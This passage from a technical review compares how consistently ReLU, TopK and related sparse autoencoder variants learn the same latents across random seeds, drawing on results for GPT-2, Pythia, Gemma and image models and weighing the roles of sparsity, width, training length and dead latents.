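| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

At nearly equal sparsity, the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 has 81.0% stable latents, and the TopK SAE with $k=64$ has 52.2%. At this dictionary width, the ReLU SAE has about 50 unstable latents and the TopK SAE about 1,600. But the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, about 1.5 times the 10.8% that the TopK SAE leaves.

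ReLU is still clearly more reproducible when reconstruction is nearly equal. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 has an EV of 0.856 and 76.4% stable latents, while the TopK SAE with $k=32$ has an EV of 0.862 and 61.9% stable latents. ReLU's lead is 14.5 points here, down from 29 at equal sparsity, so the difference in reconstruction may account for about half of the lead at equal sparsity. The ReLU SAE also needs almost three times as many active latents to explain about the same variance, which is a drawback for researchers who want short descriptions of each activation.

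The sparser ReLU SAE has a lower EV than any TopK SAE in the table. Across the four TopK rows, the stable share rose by about 3 percentage points for each 0.01 drop in EV. If that trend continued down to the ReLU SAE's EV of 0.833, a TopK SAE with a smaller $k$ would have about 70% stable latents, still about 10 points below the ReLU SAE. This rough estimate from four rows suggests that a smaller $k$ would narrow the gap on this layer without closing it.

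Applying the limit to a whole batch instead of to each input made almost no difference. BatchTopK and TopK have the same EV at 64 active latents, and their stable shares differ by 0.1 points. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the fixed limit itself is the main source of seed dependence. The two studies also disagree on this smaller question, since Song and colleagues had found BatchTopK somewhat less consistent than TopK on both of their models.

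HierarchicalTopK improves agreement across seeds without an L1 penalty. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct the activation at several values of $k$ at once. Its stable share is almost 20 points above that of ordinary TopK at the same L0, though its EV is 0.016 lower. It also beats the TopK SAE with $k=32$ on both EV and stability. A hard limit on active latents is therefore compatible with much better agreement than plain TopK achieves. By contrast, Song and colleagues found low agreement for Matryoshka BatchTopK, which nests whole dictionaries instead of limits on the number of active latents.

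### How firm the GPT-2 comparison is

The main TopK setting uses 96 seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues do not give the number of seeds for the ReLU SAEs or the other types they compare, and that number affects the scores. For example, a latent with a true 93% chance of reappearing falls just under the threshold for a stable latent, but it has about a 20% chance of being counted as stable by luck with 95 comparisons and about a 59% chance with 20. If the ReLU runs used fewer seeds, the share of their latents counted as stable could be too high.

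The same paper also gives a second set of figures for TopK SAEs on the same layer and at the same width, with 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable latents instead of 52.2% and 9.8%. The 7.5-point difference in stable latents gives an idea of how much the scores can vary. It is large enough to matter for close comparisons, but it is about half of ReLU's lead at equal reconstruction and a quarter of its lead at equal sparsity.

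The similarity cutoff matters less. At every cutoff Gerasimov and colleagues tried, the ReLU SAEs were the most stable, and TopK and BatchTopK were almost identical.

Longer training does not remove the instability of TopK either. In their main TopK setting, Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Since 10 billion tokens is 20 times what Song and colleagues used, this makes it less likely that longer training would make TopK SAEs fully reproducible. The sweep covered only TopK at $k=64$, so it does not show how ReLU's lead changes with training.

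The comparison of SAE types covers one layer of one model, and TopK's instability varies widely elsewhere. On Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share of TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents was 4.2% at layer 7, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.5% at layer 18. On Pythia-160M, it reached 46.8% at layer 7 with 65,536 latents. Where TopK's unstable share is already close to zero, ReLU has little room to reduce it. But only 56.3% of the TopK latents at layer 12 of Gemma were stable, so a ReLU SAE could still have an advantage among the latents that are neither stable nor unstable.

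Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable latents matter. They removed random groups of latents from the TopK reconstructions, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activation frequency. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the EV or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. By this test, the part of a TopK dictionary that changes with the seed is mostly minor. Explanations of the unstable latents mentioned substrings, prefixes and punctuation more often, while explanations of the stable ones mentioned phrases and grammatical roles more often. Together, the unstable latents span a similar region of the activation space in each run, which may mean that TopK SAEs find the same region and divide it up differently.

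In a further experiment, they pooled the latents of several TopK SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. A new SAE initialized with these latents reached almost the usual EV after a short training run of about 2 million tokens, with fewer unstable latents. So a TopK dictionary can combine good reconstruction with a low share of unstable latents. But the method selects latents already known to recur, which takes several full training runs, and it does not make a single run more reproducible.

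### The same comparison on other models

The evidence for ReLU extends beyond GPT-2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which found ReLU ahead on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, also covers six other models. The SAEs are four times as wide as the activations, and the ReLU penalty is set to target an L0 of 64. The table shows five of the six models, and the sixth, Gemma-2-9B, has the same order. The shares come from nearest-neighbor matching of decoder directions with the usual 0.7 cutoff. The last two columns apply the same test to only the 50 most important latents, those whose removal most damages the model's predictions.

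| Model | Shared, TopK (L0) | Shared, ReLU (L0) | Top 50 shared, TopK | Top 50 shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% (64.0) | 78.0% (49.2) | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% (64.0) | 83.9% (52.3) | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.2% (64.0) | 84.5% (54.6) | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% (63.7) | 80.0% (62.8) | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.4% (64.0) | 69.2% (73.6) | 6.0% | 97.0% |

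ReLU leads by 14 to 31 points across the whole dictionary. In the first three rows the ReLU SAEs are sparser than the TopK ones, which probably helps them, since agreement tends to fall as L0 rises. But ReLU also leads on Llama, where the two L0 values are almost equal, and on Qwen, where the ReLU SAE uses more latents per input. BatchTopK stayed within 10 points of TopK on every model and never reached the ReLU figure.

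The result is more extreme for the 50 most important latents. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 in a TopK SAE had no match in a second run. The cause is massive activations, a few coordinates that take enormous values at certain tokens. They make a single direction account for more than 90% of the activation variance in the five models above. A TopK SAE reconstructs this direction from several dozen latents that partly cancel each other, and each seed produces a different set. The ReLU SAEs avoid the problem, apparently because such cancellation increases the L1 penalty.

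This seems to conflict with the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents contribute little, but the two tests select latents differently. Only about 1% of the latents in use reconstruct the dominant direction, so a random sample of unstable latents consists mostly of ordinary ones, while a ranking by importance puts this 1% at the top. Preprocessing may also play a role, because Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activations by their standard deviation, and normalization greatly weakened the effect of the dominant direction in some of the public SAEs that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines.

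ReLU's lead across the whole dictionary comes mostly from ordinary latents, not from massive activations. When the dominant direction was absent from the training data for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important TopK latents with a match rose from 5.5% to 79.5%. But the share for the whole TopK dictionary changed little, from 46.6% to 44.3%, while the ReLU share rose from 78.0% to 82.4%.

These SAEs are small by current standards, with 3,072 latents on GPT-2 and 16,384 on Llama, and their training data came from a pool of only 5 million tokens. The scores also exclude latents that activate on fewer than about one token in a thousand. Such rare latents are often the least reproducible, and wide dictionaries contain many of them. The figures are therefore good evidence that ReLU better reproduces the frequently active part of a small dictionary, but weaker evidence about wide dictionaries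 such as the 131,000-latent SAEs on Llama.

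## The case that the ranking depends on the training setup

A third position in the debate between Song and colleagues and the researchers who disagree with them is that neither TopK nor ReLU reproduces better in general. Width, sparsity, training data and training length all affect the agreement score, sometimes more than switching from ReLU to TopK does. The ranking of the two types would then depend on the settings a research team chose.

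### Thirty-six settings under one protocol

Choi and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea. They trained six types of SAE on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and the language models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. All four models have activations with 768 entries, so the SAE widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents are 4, 8 and 16 times the activation size. At each width, the target L0 was 32, 64 or 128. They used three seeds for each of the 36 combinations of model, width and target L0, and the seed also changed the order of the data. The language SAEs trained on 500 million tokens of web text, and the image SAEs trained on one pass over about 1.2 million images. All of them used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the same as in Song and colleagues' sweep.

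The study was meant to test a new method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for every input. ReLU and TopK were only baselines, so the researchers had little reason to favor either.

The table gives the cross-seed similarity of decoder directions after one-to-one matching, a score comparable to PW-MCC. Each cell lists the scores for ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, in that order.

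| Model and width | L0 near 32 | L0 near 64 | L0 near 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 4× | 0.74 / 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.65 / 0.51 |
| CLIP, 8× | 0.52 / 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.53 |
| CLIP, 16× | 0.33 / 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.60 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.48 |
| DINOv2, 4× | 0.79 / 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.82 / 0.80 |
| DINOv2, 8× | 0.57 / 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.73 / 0.65 |
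| DINOv2, 16× | 0.38 / 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 4× | 0.91 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.70 |
| GPT-2, 8× | 0.79 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.72 / 0.72 |
| GPT-2, 16× | 0.42 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M, 4× | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Pythia-160M, 8× | 0.89 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.67 / 0.69 |
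| Pythia-160M, 16× | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.61 / 0.63 |

ReLU scores higher than TopK in 21 of the 36 settings and lower in the other 15. The average lead is about 0.10 where ReLU is ahead and 0.11 where TopK is ahead, and the overall averages are almost the same, at 0.74 for ReLU and 0.73 for TopK. BatchTopK beats ReLU in 8 settings and ties it in one. When agreement is measured by the correlation between matched latents' activations, TopK scores higher than ReLU overall, at 0.69 versus 0.66.

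Other settings can affect the score more than the choice between TopK and ReLU. On Pythia, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the TopK score by 0.14 to 0.17, while the average gap between ReLU and TopK on that model is 0.11. On CLIP at an L0 near 32, going from the narrowest to the widest dictionary lowers the TopK score by 0.32 and the ReLU score by 0.41.

### Where the order changes

The ranking varies most clearly with the type of model. ReLU reproduces better across seeds in 16 of the 18 language settings, and TopK does in 13 of the 18 image settings.

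Sparsity also affects the ranking. ReLU is ahead in 4 of the 12 settings with an L0 near 32, 7 of 12 near 64 and 10 of 12 near 128. The TopK score usually falls as $k$ grows, while the ReLU score falls more slowly or rises, as it does in the wider dictionaries on both image models. Song and colleagues selected a TopK SAE with $k=20$ as their best on Pythia, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared the types on GPT-2 at an L0 of about 62 and above. The two studies therefore worked in ranges that favor different types, but this can't fully explain why their results differ, because ReLU also leads on Pythia at an L0 near 32.

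ReLU reproduces better than TopK across seeds in 9 of 12 settings at the smallest dictionary width, but in only 6 of 12 at each of the larger widths.

Song and colleagues found that BatchTopK reproduces worse than TopK, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two reproduce equally well. In the table, BatchTopK scores lower than TopK in all 18 image settings, by about 0.1 on average. On the language models the two score nearly the same, with BatchTopK slightly ahead in the wider Pythia dictionaries. The language results therefore agree with Gerasimov and colleagues, even on the model where Song and colleagues measured a gap of 0.05.

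### Equal sparsity or equal reconstruction

At similar L0, the ReLU SAE has a lower EV than the TopK SAE in all 36 settings, by between 0.01 and 0.06. The next table therefore compares the two types at similar EV on the language models. For each width, it shows the TopK SAE with $k=32$ and the sparsest ReLU SAE that reconstructs at least as well.

| Model and width | TopK EV | TopK similarity | ReLU L0 | ReLU EV | ReLU similarity |
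|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4× | 0.89 | 0.83 | 68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2, 8× | 0.91 | 0.82 | 67 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2, 16× | 0.92 | 0.80 | 133 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M, 4× | 0.90 | 0.84 | 126 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M, 8× | 0.91 | 0.81 | 123 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M, 16× | 0.92 | 0.78 | 130 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

When the SAEs are matched on explained variance (EV), ReLU leads TopK by 0.04 to 0.07 on GPT-2. On Pythia it leads by 0.02 or not at all, and it needs about four times as many active latents per input (L0) to reach the same EV. So on Pythia, ReLU is clearly ahead at fixed L0 and about level with TopK at fixed EV. The EV matching is only approximate, because the published figures have two decimals and some vary by 0.02 between seeds.

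On DINOv2, neither architecture consistently wins the same comparison. ReLU trails by 0.04 at the smallest width, ties at the middle width and leads by 0.12 at the largest, where the TopK SAEs had an unusually high and variable number of dead latents. On CLIP, no ReLU SAE of any sparsity reaches the EV of the TopK SAE with $k=32$.

### How far the protocol can be trusted

One detail of the protocol favors ReLU. Among the L1 weights that brought the ReLU SAEs within about 15% of the target L0, the researchers kept the one with the highest product of cross-seed similarity and the share of usable latents, meaning those that are neither dead nor near-duplicates. On Pythia, the TopK score drops by 0.05 to 0.10 when $k$ doubles, so a 15% lower L0 might raise the score by about 0.02. That could change which architecture scores higher in the closest settings, but it would not explain ReLU's leads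 of 0.08 to 0.19 in most of the Pythia settings.

Near-duplicates could also inflate the ReLU score, because if one direction appears several times in both dictionaries, each copy has a close match in the other. Choi and colleagues measured this effect on a version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar latents. Removing duplicates eliminated 29% of the latents on Pythia and lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.79. The ReLU SAEs on Pythia have fewer duplicates, at most about 11% of the dictionary. The share of duplicates is lowest near an L0 of 128, where ReLU's lead over TopK is largest, so duplicates can explain only a small part of the lead.

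The contrast between image and language models is harder to interpret because their SAEs also trained for very different numbers of steps. One pass over ImageNet in batches of 128 images is about 10,000 steps, while the language SAEs trained for about 122,000. TopK's advantage on images could come from the activations themselves or from stopping early. Testing this would require training both types of SAE on images for much longer.

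The training text is another possible explanation for the conflict. In the forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, the share of latents that matched between two seeds fell from 83% to 55% as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, with both runs trained on OpenWebText. Two SAEs trained on different text collections matched much less, between 6% and 29%. But when both runs used children's stories instead of web text, the match at 12,288 latents was 56%. The choice of text therefore mattered little at that width as long as both runs used the same text. This makes it less likely that Song and colleagues' use of the Pile, where others used web text, explains the conflict.

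### How much k changes a TopK SAE

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* isolates the effect of $k$ with nine main SAEs, three seeds each for $k=64$, $128$ and $256$. All nine are TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on the 512-dimensional activations of layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with the same data in the same order. A latent counts as stable if it has a match in both other seeds at the usual cutoff of 0.7.

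After 1 billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 55.7% at $k=128$ and 3.4% at $k=256$. This drop of about 60 points is twice the 29-point gap between ReLU and TopK that Gerasimov and colleagues measured at nearly equal sparsity. But $k=256$ is an extreme setting, since an SAE that uses 256 latents to describe 512 numbers is hardly sparse, and few researchers would use one.

At $k=256$, 69.3% of the latents were dead, compared with under 2% at the smaller values. Leaving out the dead latents raised the stable share only to about 16%. To check whether the 0.7 cutoff was too strict for this dictionary, the researchers replaced it with one based on the similarity of latents to random others. The matched share at $k=256$ then rose to at most 15%, against 66% or more at the smaller values. A large $k$ therefore also reduces agreement among the working latents.

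Longer training greatly increased the share of stable latents at the smaller values of $k$. Among latents that were either stable or absent from both other seeds, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. At $k=256$ this share stayed close to zero throughout.

The paper's main result is that stable latents tend to have higher neighbor crowding than unstable ones. Neighbor crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every seed would be forced to find isolated directions, while crowded regions would leave room for different solutions. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time, whereas activation frequency identifies the stable one only 61% of the time. A classifier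 that combined crowding with five other statistics from a single run was right 87% of the time.

Two checks suggest that crowding doesn't predict matches merely because a crowded latent has many directions near it, any of which could pass the cutoff. When the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its geometry but breaks any correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. A stable latent and its match also tended to activate on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match was nearly uncorrelated with the stable latent.

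This may affect the ranking, because the ReLU SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained on language models contain many more near-duplicate directions than the TopK SAEs. On Pythia, at the largest width and an L0 near 64, the counts are 1,040 for ReLU and 50 for TopK. If crowded latents also recur more often in ReLU SAEs, denser dictionaries could partly explain why those SAEs agree across seeds. Nobody has tested this, as the crowding study includes only TopK SAEs.

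### Training time and the level of chance

Liu, whose TopK SAEs kept gaining agreement long after reconstruction had settled, argues that any agreement score needs a baseline, namely the score that two random dictionaries would get. For nearest-neighbor matching, mathematics gives this level without any training. Take one latent and a dictionary of $F$ random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions. Each direction has a cosine similarity $c$ with the latent, and $c$ is distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The density is

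$$g(c)\propto(1-c^2)^{(n-3)/2}.$$

The matching keeps only the largest of the $F$ similarities. If $G(c)$ is the probability that a single similarity falls below $c$, then $G(c)^F$ is the probability that all of them do, and the expected best match is

$$m(F,n)=\int_{-1}^{1}c\,F\,g(c)\,G(c)^{F-1}\,dc.$$

With 768-entry activations and 12,288 latents, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036. The highest of 12,288 draws is about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the chance level is about 0.14. Liu's calculated chance levels were within 0.03% of measured ones for spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

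Raw similarities from models of different sizes are not directly comparable, because chance similarity is higher when activations have fewer dimensions. On Liu's small arithmetic model, which has 128-dimensional activations, chance similarity is about 0.30, so the final TopK similarity of 0.73 is only about 2.4 times chance. The same score on Pythia-160M would be about five times chance.

The chance baseline depends only on $F$ and $n$, so it is the same for TopK and ReLU at the same width on the same model and cannot determine which reproduces better. It also does not explain why agreement falls as dictionaries get wider, since quadrupling the width in Choi and colleagues' settings raises the baseline by only about 0.01. The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Real decoder directions concentrate where the activations are, so two unrelated dictionaries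 could score somewhat above the baseline.

Liu's results on Pythia-410M suggest that some apparent effects of width are effects of training time. Early in training, agreement seemed to depend on a threshold in the ratio of the SAE's latents to the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. With enough training, SAEs with ratios from 1.3 to 10 all reached agreement between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level, and the threshold disappeared.

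Similarity scores between seeds can also be too high early in training. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, a common way to bring them back into use, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. A comparison of two SAE types at epoch 10 would have measured a side effect of the restarts.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that when compute is limited, decoder similarity can stay within 1.5% of the random level even after reconstruction appears to have converged. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement between the latents' activations lagged behind. The paper also recommends treating scores from pairs of seeds as dependent, because with three seeds, each run appears in two of the three pairs. The spread across pairs, which is all that most studies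 in this dispute could report, may therefore understate the uncertainty.

No study here follows both TopK and ReLU SAEs over a long run, so it remains unknown whether the stopping point changes their order.

### Why the order stays the same on GPT-2

If the ranking depends on the training setup, that should explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU ahead at every cutoff and sparsity level they tried. This is partly because they varied few of the settings that matter. They used one layer, one width and two ReLU SAEs, with an L0 of 62 and 91. Changing the cutoff rescores the same trained SAEs, so it does not test the training setup.

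Choi and colleagues found the same order in that range. On GPT-2, ReLU leads by 0.04 to 0.16 in all six settings with an L0 near 64 or 128. TopK overtakes it only in the two wider dictionaries at an L0 near 32. Gerasimov and colleagues tested no ReLU SAE that sparse, so their finding that the order stays constant is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that it changes.

The result from Song and colleagues remains hard to explain. Their Pythia-160M SAEs resemble Choi and colleagues' widest SAEs in model, learning rate and number of training tokens, and the widths are close, at 16,384 and 12,288 latents. The TopK scores are also close, at 0.82 for Song and colleagues and 0.78 for Choi and colleagues at $k=32$, but the ReLU scores are 0.47 and 0.80 respectively. Choosing the best sparsity for each SAE type, as Song and colleagues did, would not remove the conflict, because Choi and colleagues'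 best scores at 12,288 latents are 0.85 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK.

For the training setup to decide the ranking, some setting must be able to lower a ReLU SAE's score by more than 0.3 while barely changing a TopK SAE's. Choi and colleagues report one drop of that size in their language results. On GPT-2 at the largest width, the ReLU score falls from 0.80 at an L0 of 64 to 0.42 at an L0 of 30, while the TopK score rises from 0.76 to 0.80. In the sparser ReLU SAEs, an average of 7,243 of the 12,288 latents were dead.

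## Whether dead and rarely active latents decide the score

In the GPT-2 case above, 59% of the ReLU SAE's latents never activated. Dead latents add nothing to a reconstruction, but PW-MCC and most other agreement scores still include their decoder directions. ReLU SAEs often have more dead latents than TopK SAEs, so part of TopK's lead may come from counting latents that no researcher would use.

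### How latents die and how training revives them

A latent learns only from inputs that activate it. When its raw value is below zero, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change to the latent's weights would not alter the output, so training does not update them. If the raw value is below zero on every input, the latent stops learning, and nothing in the basic loss can reactivate it.

The L1 penalty pushes latents toward this state. In the earlier worked example with $\lambda=0.8$, activating a latent lowers the loss only if its raw value exceeds $\lambda/2=0.4$. Below that, the added penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, so training pushes the latent down until it stays off. As Brzozowski and Chung point out, shutting off a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction reduces the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Latents are probably most at risk early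 in training, when their random directions fit the data poorly. Brzozowski and Chung, like Song and colleagues, phased in the penalty over the first 5,000 steps, which gives latents some time to become useful.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, but only the $k$ latents with the largest values on an input learn from it. A latent that never ranks among them gets no updates while the others improve. Raising $k$ lets more latents learn from each input but does not always prevent dead latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, most latents in the $k=256$ SAEs were dead despite an auxiliary loss.

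A dead latent keeps the direction it had when it stopped learning. If it died early, that direction is close to its random start, which differs between seeds. The latent's best match in another SAE is then at chance level, about 0.14 for 768-dimensional activations.

Developers have several ways to revive dead latents. Resampling periodically gives them new weights, usually pointing toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The auxiliary loss works continuously. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead after 20 consecutive batches (about 164,000 tokens) without an activation, then train the dead latents with the largest values on the current batch to reconstruct the remaining error. This moves the latents away from their random start and toward parts of the data that the SAE has not yet explained.

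### How dead latents change an average

In an invented example, a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE each have 10,000 latents. The ReLU SAE has 6,000 live latents, with an agreement score of 0.90 across seeds, and 4,000 dead ones, with a score of 0.15. All 10,000 TopK latents are live, with a score of 0.80.

| Invented example | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Agreement of live latents | 0.90 | 0.80 |
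| Agreement of dead latents | 0.15 | none dead |
| Agreement over the whole dictionary | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The ReLU average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, so ReLU scores lower than TopK over the whole dictionary but higher over the live latents. The live-latent score is more relevant to a researcher who has found an interesting latent and wants to know whether it would reappear under another seed. A researcher who wants as many reproducible latents as possible from a dictionary of fixed width would prefer the TopK SAE, which has 10,000 of them, compared with 6,000 for ReLU.

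Results from Choi and colleagues suggest that real scores can behave this way. If the score of 0.42 for the GPT-2 SAEs with 59% dead latents covers the whole dictionary, and the dead latents match at 0.14, the live ones must match at about 0.82. That is plausible for about 5,000 live latents, since the ReLU dictionaries with 3,072 and 6,144 latents scored 0.91 and 0.79 at similar sparsity. So the sharp drop at the largest width probably comes from dead latents, while the live ones still agreed well.

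ConSDL, the method proposed in the same study, is a second case. Without a step that corrects for shrinkage, 9,767 of its 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M died, and agreement was 0.29. With that step, none died and agreement was 0.84. The step also raised explained variance from 0.69 to 0.92, so dead latents were not the only thing that changed.

### How many dead latents the Song result would need

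Song and colleagues found fewer dead latents in their TopK and gated SAEs on Pythia than in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. For the ReLU SAE, the histogram of similarities between matched latents peaks at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. They plot how often latents activate but do not report what share of latents are dead in each type of SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung found that about 20% of the latents in their ReLU SAEs were dead at a width of 4,096. They used the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B as Song and colleagues, with the same batch size and learning rate, but a tenth of the training tokens. The table below uses that 20% to estimate how well the live ReLU latents agreed. It also gives the share of dead latents at which the live ones would have agreed as well as the TopK latents did. The estimates assume that dead latents match at the chance level, about 0.14 on Pythia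 and 0.09 on Gemma, and that TopK has almost no dead latents.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, whole dictionary | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| ReLU, whole dictionary | 0.474 | 0.572 |
| ReLU, live latents, if 20% are dead | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Dead share needed for live ReLU latents to equal TopK | 51% | 31% |

With 20% of latents dead, TopK would still lead by about 0.26 on Pythia and 0.10 on Gemma. The true dead shares could be higher, because the dictionaries in the Song study were four times as wide on Pythia and sixteen times as wide on Gemma. Erasing the lead on Gemma would take a dead share of 31%, which is plausible. On Pythia it would take half the dictionary, which is a lot, though Choi and colleagues saw a larger share on GPT-2. If dead latents match at zero, as the histogram suggests, the share needed on Pythia drops to 42%.

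The penalty sweep is evidence against such a large role for dead latents on Pythia. A stronger penalty usually kills more latents, and dead latents lower the score. Yet among the ReLU SAEs, the one with the strongest penalty, 0.06, scored best. The even lower scores at weaker penalties are hard to explain by dead latents alone, unless those SAEs also had many of them.

It is also unclear why TopK had fewer dead latents. Song and colleagues do not list resampling or an auxiliary loss in their training settings for any SAE type, but their code may still have included one or both. If only the TopK SAEs had such a remedy, part of the gap would come from the remedy rather than the activation function.

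### Agreement by activation frequency

Latents that are rarely active but not dead may also lower the score. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their TopK SAEs on Pythia by the activation frequency of the less active latent in each pair.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
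| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The groups contain 16,263 of the 16,384 latents. The missing 121 probably belong to pairs in which at least one latent never activated. Even if all 121 scored zero, leaving them out would raise the average by less than 0.01, so the TopK score is almost the same over the whole dictionary as over the live latents.

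The table also shows that rare activation alone cannot fully explain the low ReLU score. If every ReLU latent were as rare as the 127 rarest TopK latents and agreed as well across seeds, the ReLU SAE would score 0.514, still above its actual 0.474. Many ReLU latents must therefore either be dead or agree less well than TopK latents of the same frequency. A plot in the same paper compares the two types by frequency, but it gives numbers only for TopK, so the two possibilities are hard to separate.

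A synthetic experiment in the same paper suggests why rare latents agree less. It trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents on 800 true features, split into ten groups of 80, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that rule, the most common group gets about 36 latents, and the rarest gets one or two for its 80 features. Which of the 80 those latents represent can easily change with the seed. A real SAE probably has the same problem with uncommon concepts, whichever activation function it uses.

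### Which latents count as live

Studies use very different cutoffs for counting a latent as dead, which complicates the seemingly obvious remedy of scoring only live latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how the share of dead latents depends on sample size and found that it levels off at about 100,000 examples.

 The table converts each rule into a rough activation rate.

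| Study | Rule for a dead or excluded latent | Cutoff, activations per million |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | never activates on the evaluation data (20 million tokens for language models) | 0.05 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues (during training) | no activation in about 164,000 tokens | 6 |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | no activation in 100,000 examples | 10 |
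| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens | 76 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | active on fewer than about one token in a thousand | 1,000 |

These cutoffs differ by a factor of 20,000. A cutoff of 76 would remove at least 16% of the latents in the frequency table's TopK dictionary, and a cutoff of 1,000 would remove roughly three quarters.

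The choice of activation cutoff can change how much stability appears to differ between SAEs. In the crowding study, the stable share of the whole dictionary was 8.5 points higher at $k=64$ than at $k=128$, but 97.3% of latents passed the cutoff at $k=64$, compared with 89.4% at $k=128$. If all the stable latents passed, about 66% of live latents were stable at $k=64$ and about 62% at $k=128$, a gap of about 4 points.

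A live-only score can also rise when an SAE loses latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added an L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. It counted a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1, regardless of how often the latent activated. The strictly shared fraction of alive latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k=40$ only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were still alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would probably learn similar ones, but it did not test this.

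The same caution applies to ReLU SAEs with many dead latents, because their live latents form a smaller dictionary, and smaller dictionaries usually agree better across seeds. A fair comparison of live latents only would therefore need to match the number of live latents as well as L0.

None of the studies central to the dispute scores both ReLU and TopK on live latents alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest. Its cutoff excludes dead and rarely active latents from both kinds of autoencoder, and with that cutoff ReLU scored higher than TopK on every model.

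### What dead latents cannot explain

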